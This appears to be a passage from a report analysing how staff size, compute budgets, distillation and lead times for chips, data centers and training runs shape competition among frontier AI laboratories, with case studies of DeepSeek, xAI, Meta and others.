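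Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to produce papers among the 5% that most strongly build on earlier work. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't establish that small teams disrupt more. The new index's success at picking out famous papers doesn't settle whether they do, because a famous paper can develop an existing idea.

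Extending known ideas may be what improves a laboratory's next model. Neither index measures that improvement, and neither side estimates the effect of adding one more person to a given team.

### AI research teams

Author counts for AI papers are easier to find than estimates of what each additional author contributes. The average AI paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024 (*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, 2026). On the preprint site arXiv, academic AI teams grew from about four authors in 2021 to about five in 2025, and all-industry teams were substantially larger (*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, 2026).

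Some of this growth may reflect a change in who gets credit. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the number of authors per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, partly because of broader norms for listing contributors. Reference lists grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022. The original disruption index would therefore have the problem that Huang and Xie describe if it were applied to these papers.

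*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in computer science papers. But a count of papers gives a minor result the same weight as the invention of the transformer. A laboratory can't use these studies to estimate how much better its next model would be with twice the staff.

### A few exceptional people or many ordinary ones

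Laboratories compete for a few well-known researchers by offering them far higher pay than most of their colleagues receive. This makes more sense if a company believes that individuals differ greatly and that it can recognize the best ones. If ten ordinary hires could do the same work, the company could employ them for much less, so the high pay doesn't show that adding more researchers brings a high return.

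A small difference in ability can be worth a lot when one person's decisions affect a large computing budget. Anthropic used an estimated $5.9 billion of development compute in the first half of 2026. If one researcher's judgment had made that compute 1% more productive, the gain would have been worth about $59 million. A second researcher with the same ideas would have added much less, because the company needs each idea only once.

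Pay is poor evidence of how much researchers differ in productivity. A company may pay to keep someone's knowledge from a competitor, or to release a model a few weeks earlier when being first brings in customers. Either reason could justify a huge salary even if the person barely speeds up research.

A laboratory may need to hire many people to find the few who will have the best ideas, as in the example with one programmer in 100. It needs fewer hires if it can recognize those people from their earlier work.

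Brooks's answer was the surgical team, in which a few specialists write most of the code and everyone else helps them work faster. Gut and Goldman describe some support for this in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The study measured effective team size, which equals the headcount if everyone does the same amount of work and is smaller if a few people do most of it. If one of ten people does half the work and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective size is 6. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive.

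### How far the results apply to a frontier laboratory

A frontier laboratory is more like many small teams that share a computing cluster and a codebase than like one large open-source project. If 1,000 researchers work in groups of five, findings about five-person teams may describe their daily work better than findings about teams of 1,000. Doubling the staff could double the number of groups rather than their size. The studies of scientific papers don't address this case, because they look at team size and not at how many teams an organization has.

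Most open-source developers can work on their own computers, so a new group takes no computing power from the others. At an AI laboratory, a new group competes with existing groups for chips, and the shortage of research compute discussed earlier limits how much it can contribute.

Groups that share a codebase still face the coordination problem that small groups are meant to avoid. A change that helps one group's experiment can break another's, and before a final training run somebody has to combine the groups' improvements and check that they work together. The open-source results are most relevant to this shared work, although a laboratory's paid, full-time staff should coordinate more easily than volunteers who come and go. Gote and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of adding programmers to the shared training software than to the effect of adding a research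 group with its own problem and chips.

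## Laboratories compared: small teams, large budgets and late entrants

Comparing AI laboratories gives more direct evidence than studying open-source projects and scientific papers as stand-ins for them. Some laboratories have thousands of employees and others a few dozen, and their budgets differ even more. But only a handful of companies have built models near the frontier, and each publishes different facts about itself.

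The table below covers six laboratories. Anthropic's headcount comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* and its compute spending from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's figures are for SpaceX's AI business. They come from Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* and CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The author counts come from Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) and a June 2026 Hoover Institution update.

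The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index. They all date from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. They are old, but they are comparable because they all come from the same version of the index.

| Laboratory | People | Compute | Spending | Recent model | Index score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 employees (September 2026) | Missing | $8.95 billion on compute (first half of 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 64 (Claude Opus 4) |
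| OpenAI | 265 authors of one report (December 2024) | Missing | $50 billion on compute (2026, forecast) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 70 (o3) |
| Google DeepMind | Missing | 1 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents (late 2025, estimate) | Missing | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 70 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | Missing | 1.7 gigawatts, including capacity rented to others (September 2026) | $16.4 billion of capital spending (third quarter of 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 73 (Grok 4) |
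| Meta | Missing | Missing | $72 billion of capital spending, whole company (2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Missing |
| DeepSeek | 356 authors of seven papers (2024 to April 2026) | 2,048 H800 chips for V3 (2024) | Missing | V4 (April 2026) | 68 (R1, May 2025 version) |

These figures can't be used to calculate capability per employee because they count different groups. Anthropic's 5,300 people include its sales and legal staff, while OpenAI's 265 are the names on the safety report for one model, o1. Author lists can also include people who did no research. Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek's V3 paper listed 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. The size of DeepSeek's team ranges from 18 to 356, depending on the definition. The paper on its reasoning model R1 named 194 contributors but called only 18 core contributors.

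Small teams are also less unusual at the frontier than current headcounts suggest. Anthropic had about 940 employees in all roles at the end of 2024, when its Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already one of the best models available. Rai reports that by September 2026 its headcount had risen more than fivefold and its quarterly revenue 86-fold. Many of the new employees may therefore have joined to handle the company's success rather than helped cause it.

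### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the US restricted their export. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to meet the first version of the US export rules. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out to about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

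DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. Limited access to chips gives a laboratory a strong reason to look for methods that save compute, and DeepSeek published several.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data that a model stores about earlier text while it writes an answer. DeepSeek reported that V2, its first model with MLA, needed 93% less memory for this data than the company's previous large model, so the same chips could serve many more users at once.

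Another, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A common older method trains a second model to predict how well the first will do, and rewards answers that beat the prediction. With GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and the training program compares every answer with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

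Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The developer no longer needs to train and store the second model, which can be as large as the first.

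Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. The o1 estimate is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute. R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, so DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible.

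Zegart and Johnston disputed press coverage from early 2025 that often described DeepSeek's researchers as young and untested. They studied the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and found 31 who had contributed to all five. The median member of this group had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the median author of OpenAI's o1 report. OpenAI's list included more famous people, which raised its average to 4,403 citations, compared with 1,554 for the DeepSeek group. The DeepSeek group weren't beginners, though citations measure academic reputation better than they measure skill at running a large training job.

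The Hoover Institution update added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4. The pool of authors grew by 60% to 356, even though the criterion for inclusion was stricter. A core of 31 people appears on all seven papers, the same number as before, which suggests that hardly anyone from the original core had left. The pool includes people who have since left, so its growth doesn't mean that DeepSeek's staff grew by 60%.

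More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The company therefore didn't depend mainly on hiring people who had learned the methods in American laboratories, though 80 of its authors had been at a US institution at some point.

DeepSeek's team was small but well funded. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put its true compute costs at close to half a billion dollars, far above the quoted cost of V3's final run. An estimate that high probably includes chips the company used for many models and experiments. DeepSeek's success shows how much a few hundred people can do with a moderately large cluster, but it is weak evidence about what they could do without one.

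### Other small teams, with and without products

Moonshot, another Chinese company, had a similar result. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly less than the estimate for R1. Moonshot also benefited from public research, including the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun.

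Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the American company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised about $3 billion in less than a year and reportedly had around 20 employees in early 2025, or about $150 million per employee. Its stated plan was to skip ordinary products and work directly toward a safe system far more capable than people. By the end of 2025 it had released no model.

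Sutskever defended the plan on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025. He argued that larger laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in headline budgets. He added that important ideas didn't need the largest clusters of their day. The experiments behind the transformer, for example, used no more than 64 of the GPUs available in 2017.

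His first point is partly right, but OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion in 2024 on development compute outside its final training runs, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. His second point fits the history of the transformer better than it fits building a finished model, which includes many experiments that are useful only near full size. Because Safe Superintelligence has not released a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is ahead, behind or working on something that current benchmarks would not measure.

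Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune open models from companies such as Meta and Alibaba, so Thinking Machines could release it without building a frontier model of its own. Losing even a few people can matter a lot to a lab this small. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

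Small laboratories that fail get less attention than those that succeed. Inflection AI had about 70 employees and raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024. In China, 01.AI stopped training its largest models in early 2025. Looking only at DeepSeek and Moonshot could therefore make it seem more common than it is for a small team with good ideas to catch up. A fair estimate of how often this happens would require a list of every company that tried, with its budget, and nobody has published one.

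### xAI: more chips than it could use

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals, and it bought enormous amounts of computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, the AI business lost $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025. It also accounted for more than half of SpaceX's $20.74 billion in capital spending in 2025, and for $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

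xAI started late, but its spending produced a frontier model in about two years. Grok 4 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025 with a score of 73, three points above the best models from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, so xAI seems to have relied on scale more than its rivals did.

The lead didn't last, even though SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts over the following year. In November 2026 Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, told employees that it was falling behind Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. The company used less than half the capacity of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, during 2025, according to the same report.

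Technical problems explain some of the idle capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also points to the mix of GPU types inside the building.

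In a large training run, the chips usually have to finish each step together before any can start the next. Suppose 90% of the chips take one second for their share of a step and the other 10%, which are older, take two. If every chip gets an equal share, the cluster needs two seconds per step, and the faster chips sit idle half the time. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but that takes effort and rarely balances the load perfectly. Mixed chips are easier to use for serving customers, because separate groups of chips can answer different requests. Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, and planned to use it mainly to raise customers' usage limits.

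SpaceX has since begun renting out computing capacity to its competitors on a large scale. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* reports that Anthropic's contracts are worth about $3.1 billion a month. According to a SpaceX filing, Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026, though either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the end of the year. CNA reports that Reflection AI also rents capacity.

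These payments allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity SpaceX leases out. The original Anthropic contract cost $1.25 billion a month. If that paid only for the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, then at the same price the Anthropic and Google payments correspond to about 965 megawatts, or 57% of the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of September. The true share could easily be different. The price works out at nearly $8 per GPU-hour, high enough that the contract may have covered other capacity too. Newer chips should also cost more per megawatt, and SpaceX was still adding capacity to meet these contracts. But a large part of SpaceX's capacity clearly doesn't go into Grok, so dividing Grok's scores by the full 1.7 gigawatts would make xAI look even less efficient than it is.

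Musk's aims seem to have changed too. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He reportedly told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. In November the division laid off around 60 people who had worked on its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Second Thoughts had already noted departures of key staff in the spring.

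Any of these changes could have slowed Grok's progress. If xAI had kept its researchers and used all its chips for training, it might have stayed level with Anthropic, or it might have found that its methods were the problem. Its history does show that a laboratory can own chips for a year without using most of them for research.

### Meta: from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta had both chips and a large research staff when it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. It also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Scout and Maverick disappointed many developers. Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of Maverick to a popular public ranking, where it ranked higher than the version people could download.

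Behemoth was to use 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta said its training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. A complete run would have taken at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the estimate for R1. Meta never released the model, and Epoch AI mentions reports that managers discussed dropping it in favor of a closed one. Meta was not well ahead of DeepSeek that spring, so compute alone did not decide how the two laboratories compared.

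Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending heavily on people. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The press reported a few packages worth even more over several years. Meta disputed some of these accounts, and the offers that became public were probably the most extreme.

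Even such pay is small next to the cost of chips. Suppose Meta signed 50 people at $100 million each, spread over four years. The annual cost would be $1.25 billion, less than 2% of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending in 2025. The hiring would pay for itself if the new staff stayed and made those investments about 2% more productive.

The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale AI deal. Meta already had chips and data, so ten months is close to the best case for a company that has to change its team and methods. A new company would also have had to wait for hardware.

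Muse Spark returned Meta to the market, though not to the frontier. In September 2026 Meta introduced a personal assistant, also called Muse. The newsletter Big Technology found that it worked quite well, though it had expected the assistant to fail because it ran on models below the frontier. The assistant had fewer than a million daily users. Muse Spark cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A customer using equal numbers of input and output tokens would pay about an eleventh as much for Muse Spark.

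This may be enough for many uses. Big Technology cites a study by the payments company Ramp, which found that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% at the start of September. Ramp's chief economist said the competition came from other American models rather than Chinese or open ones. One month is too short to establish a trend, but a laboratory that comes third or fourth can still find customers if its models are cheap.

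It's hard to say how much of the improvement over Llama 4 came from hiring researchers from rivals, because Meta also changed its leaders, added chips and moved away from open models between the two releases. The whole industry also learned a year's worth of better methods, some of which Meta's old staff could have copied. A regression couldn't separate the effect of money from that of talent or management, because the table has only six laboratories and at least four things changed at once in each. Meta and xAI do show that the largest buyer of chips doesn't necessarily get the best model.

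### Why it costs less to catch up than to lead

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation between Altman and three members of the team behind GPT-4.5, a model that had taken hundreds of people to build. Altman asked how few people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what the company now knew. Alex Paino, one of the three, said it would probably take five to ten.

Paino's ten people would have had OpenAI's training software, data and computing cluster, which the other hundreds had spent years building, so the remark doesn't mean that any ten people could do it. They would also have needed compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% of an H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 16 million chip-hours, or roughly $32 million at $2 an hour. Better methods would lower the cost, since DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger model and used far less compute. So most of the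 people who work on a frontier model are there to find out what works, and a second team that already knows can do without them.

Another member of the team, Daniel Selsam, said just knowing that something is possible makes it much easier. A leader has to try several approaches and may abandon the right one just before it starts to work, while a follower can commit to one that somebody has already shown to work.

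Epoch AI gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but at first it revealed only the outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team, helped mostly by knowing that the problem was solvable and roughly how, had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It used roughly half the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

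Reasoning models spread faster, with several laboratories following o1 within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. The real delay was probably longer, since OpenAI had likely finished o1 some time before the announcement.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change laboratories. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French laboratory Mistral in spring 2023 and released a capable small model that September. Two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama and already knew how to run such a project, so Mistral's investors benefited from Meta's earlier spending.

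But leaders can use the same channels. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers on MLA and GRPO, and rich laboratories can hire from poor ones more easily than the reverse. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the difference is still about twofold. If copying saves leaders and followers the same fraction of their compute, it doesn't narrow a tenfold compute gap between them.

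Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Followers still have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai (which Epoch AI calls Zhipu) spent several times as much on other development compute as on final runs, and they wouldn't do that if they could copy finished recipes.

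### What distillation adds

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have no better model to learn from. In the original technique, a smaller model learns from the probability that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders who pay to use a closed model generally see only its finished text, so they train on that.

DeepSeek did this with its own R1, fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what pre-training uses. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

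| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. Judged by MATH alone, distillation appears to reduce compute by a factor of a hundred or more, but on GPQA the reduction was only severalfold. Distillation transfers narrow skills well but broad knowledge badly, and developers may choose training examples with particular benchmarks in mind.

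For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a severalfold saving. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another is GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the gap was larger on some benchmarks.

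Rivals seem to be distilling on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleged that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed for the Qwen models.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough upper limit on what such customers pay. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and adds that these probably include other laboratories. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Rivals may have paid far less than this for training data, because customers can break the terms in many other ways.

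A leading laboratory can limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. Followers also need their own reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills that work beyond the copied examples, so they have to pay for training problems and the software to run them.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag for open models at about three months. The two figures can differ because Meta, a US company, made many of the best open models in the earlier years. Both averages predate DeepSeek's release of V4. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described the open-model lag as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown.

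A lag in months can be converted into compute. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, from five times the training compute and three times the efficiency. A laboratory seven months behind then has the effective compute of a leader seven months earlier:

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9 times less

A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be about ten months behind. On these assumptions, copying and distillation have made up for about half of a tenfold gap. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 7.3-fold gap in compute, and the followers have made up for much less. The tenfold figure is also rough. It describes total compute budgets better than individual models, and the gap in budgets varies by company. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

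Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. It expects the gap between the US and China not to narrow for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. After that, the gap will depend on how quickly China's own chips improve and how many foreign chips its laboratories can rent or smuggle. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening.

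AI assistance could widen the gap between laboratories further. A laboratory with ten times the compute can run many more copies of the best models on its own research, and it can use them before anyone else. Followers get the same help only after the leader releases a model, and they have to pay the leader for it.

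## Time limits: how fast money becomes compute, staff and finished models

A laboratory can't immediately turn money into a better model, however much it raises. Factories have to make the chips, builders have to house and power them, and new staff have to learn the work.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates how long a laboratory waits as its total investment in compute grows. The amounts in the table are the levels of investment at which each constraint starts to matter, not the price of one data center or factory.

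| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

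From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and the wait grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase.

### Weeks: renting chips or moving them

In a normal market, a cloud company will rent out about a thousand GPUs at a few days' notice. A thousand H100s can perform about 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is enough to train a good small model but very little for a frontier laboratory.

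GPUs were unusually hard to rent in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand chips of every type sold out that spring. When SemiAnalysis staff looked for just 64 older GPUs, half the providers they asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

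SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in making the market sound exciting. But later prices from other sources are consistent with its account. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. The newer H200 had become 160% more expensive to rent since January, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

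A laboratory can get compute for research faster by diverting it from serving customers. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool, so in principle it could do this within days. But it earned nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $10 billion would only replace the revenue lost by moving about $1.5 billion worth of compute to research, and some customers might never come back.

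A laboratory can also take over chips that another company isn't using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Even then, some of the capacity took months to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic didn't expect the full capacity from its SpaceX contracts until December 2026. A laboratory in a hurry also gets less computing power for its money, because short-term contracts cost more.

### Months: hiring people

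Money can raise researchers' pay immediately, but higher pay increases their number only slowly because training takes years. Most research spending goes to salaries. Using US wage data, the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that increases in government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignored this rise in pay could overstate what the spending achieved by 30% to 50%.

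As a hypothetical example, suppose a 10% rise in pay increases the number of available researchers by about 3%. If all laboratories together double their spending on researchers, pay rises by about 70% and headcount by only 17%.

A single company can add staff much faster by hiring from its rivals, although this adds no researchers to the field as a whole. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, and Meta assembled a new research group within months.

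Growing quickly also creates difficulties of its own. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget between 1998 and 2003. The rapid growth and the sudden slowdown after it caused serious problems in the research job market. Laboratories had expanded and hired young scientists, who then had to compete for grants from a budget that had stopped growing.

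Freeman and Van Reenen argue for steadier growth because adjustment costs tend to rise faster than the size of the change. Suppose the disruption from hiring grows with the square of the number of people hired in a year. Hiring 100 people at once then causes twice as much disruption as hiring 50 a year for two years. The NIH is an imperfect comparison because AI companies can hire and dismiss people more easily than universities can. But AI companies also need experienced staff to train new hires, and a company that expands because of one large investment may have to shrink if no second one follows.

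### One to five years: data centers, power and factories

xAI is the best-known exception to the usual lead times for data centers. It says it completed the first Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years. The company saved time by putting the chips in a former factory in Memphis instead of constructing a new building. Its next site also went up quickly. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had no working capacity at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by mid-October.

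OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is being built at closer to the normal pace. Its developer planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Large sites open in stages, so a laboratory can use the first building while work continues on the others. Abilene had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026.

Supplying power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of two to three years for a very large power plant, assuming faster work than in the past, when the largest US plants took two to six years. SemiAnalysis reports that prices for gas turbines and for space in existing data centers jumped in early 2026, so companies seeking a quick alternative to grid power were competing for the same equipment.

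Memory also became scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Until manufacturers expand production, a laboratory that spends more on memory mostly takes it away from other buyers.

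That expansion is slow. The Dutch company ASML makes much of the equipment for advanced chip factories and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. With installation and testing, upgrading a factory takes about two years. The AI boom started faster because, as Second Thoughts points out, chip factories can easily switch from one design to another, so the AI industry could at first grow by taking capacity from other products. Once AI chips use most of the suitable capacity, further growth has to come from new equipment and buildings.

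Laboratories deal with these delays by ordering early. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic therefore ordered much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Hardly anyone would then have ordered enough chips for the fourteenfold rise in revenue that followed, so Anthropic's shortage isn't surprising.

Ordering too much is also dangerous. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. Some of the chips in its contracts won't arrive until 2028 to 2031, and demand could fall before then.

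### How long a training run should last

Once the chips are running, a developer has to decide how long to train. A longer run uses more compute, but to finish by a given date it has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. The developer can add chips during the run but can't easily redesign a half-trained model.

A simple formula captures this trade-off. The effective compute from a run of L years is proportional to:

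L × e^(−gL)

Here g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. The formula's value is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is then 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the growth rates are uncertain.

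A run of a somewhat different length achieves almost as much. A 12-month run achieves 94% of the maximum. A three-month run achieves 67% but needs only 35% as much chip time, so a laboratory that is short of chips has good reason to stop well before the limit. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 90 to 165 days.

Training runs for frontier models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, it would grow only about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer, unless laboratories added chips faster.

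The best length for a training run may already be shorter than this. It falls to 4.6 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess for all stages of training. Faster research makes long runs less attractive because the methods used at the start of a run go out of date sooner.

### Why more chips can't always shorten a run

Using three times as many chips can cut a training run from three months to one, but adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, because some of the work has to happen in order.

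In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's parameters, and share the result before starting the next batch. The text has to pass through the model's layers one after another. More chips can divide the work inside a layer or a batch, but they can't start a step before the previous one ends.

As each chip gets a smaller share of the work, it spends more of its time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second but can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. It has to perform about 600 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Exchanging data with other chips is even slower.

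Larger batches give each chip more to do, but they also have diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + n / batch size)

The constant n depends on how much the text varies randomly. With a batch of size n, each step makes half the maximum progress. Quadrupling the batch raises this to 80%, so each step takes four times the computation but makes only 1.6 times the progress.

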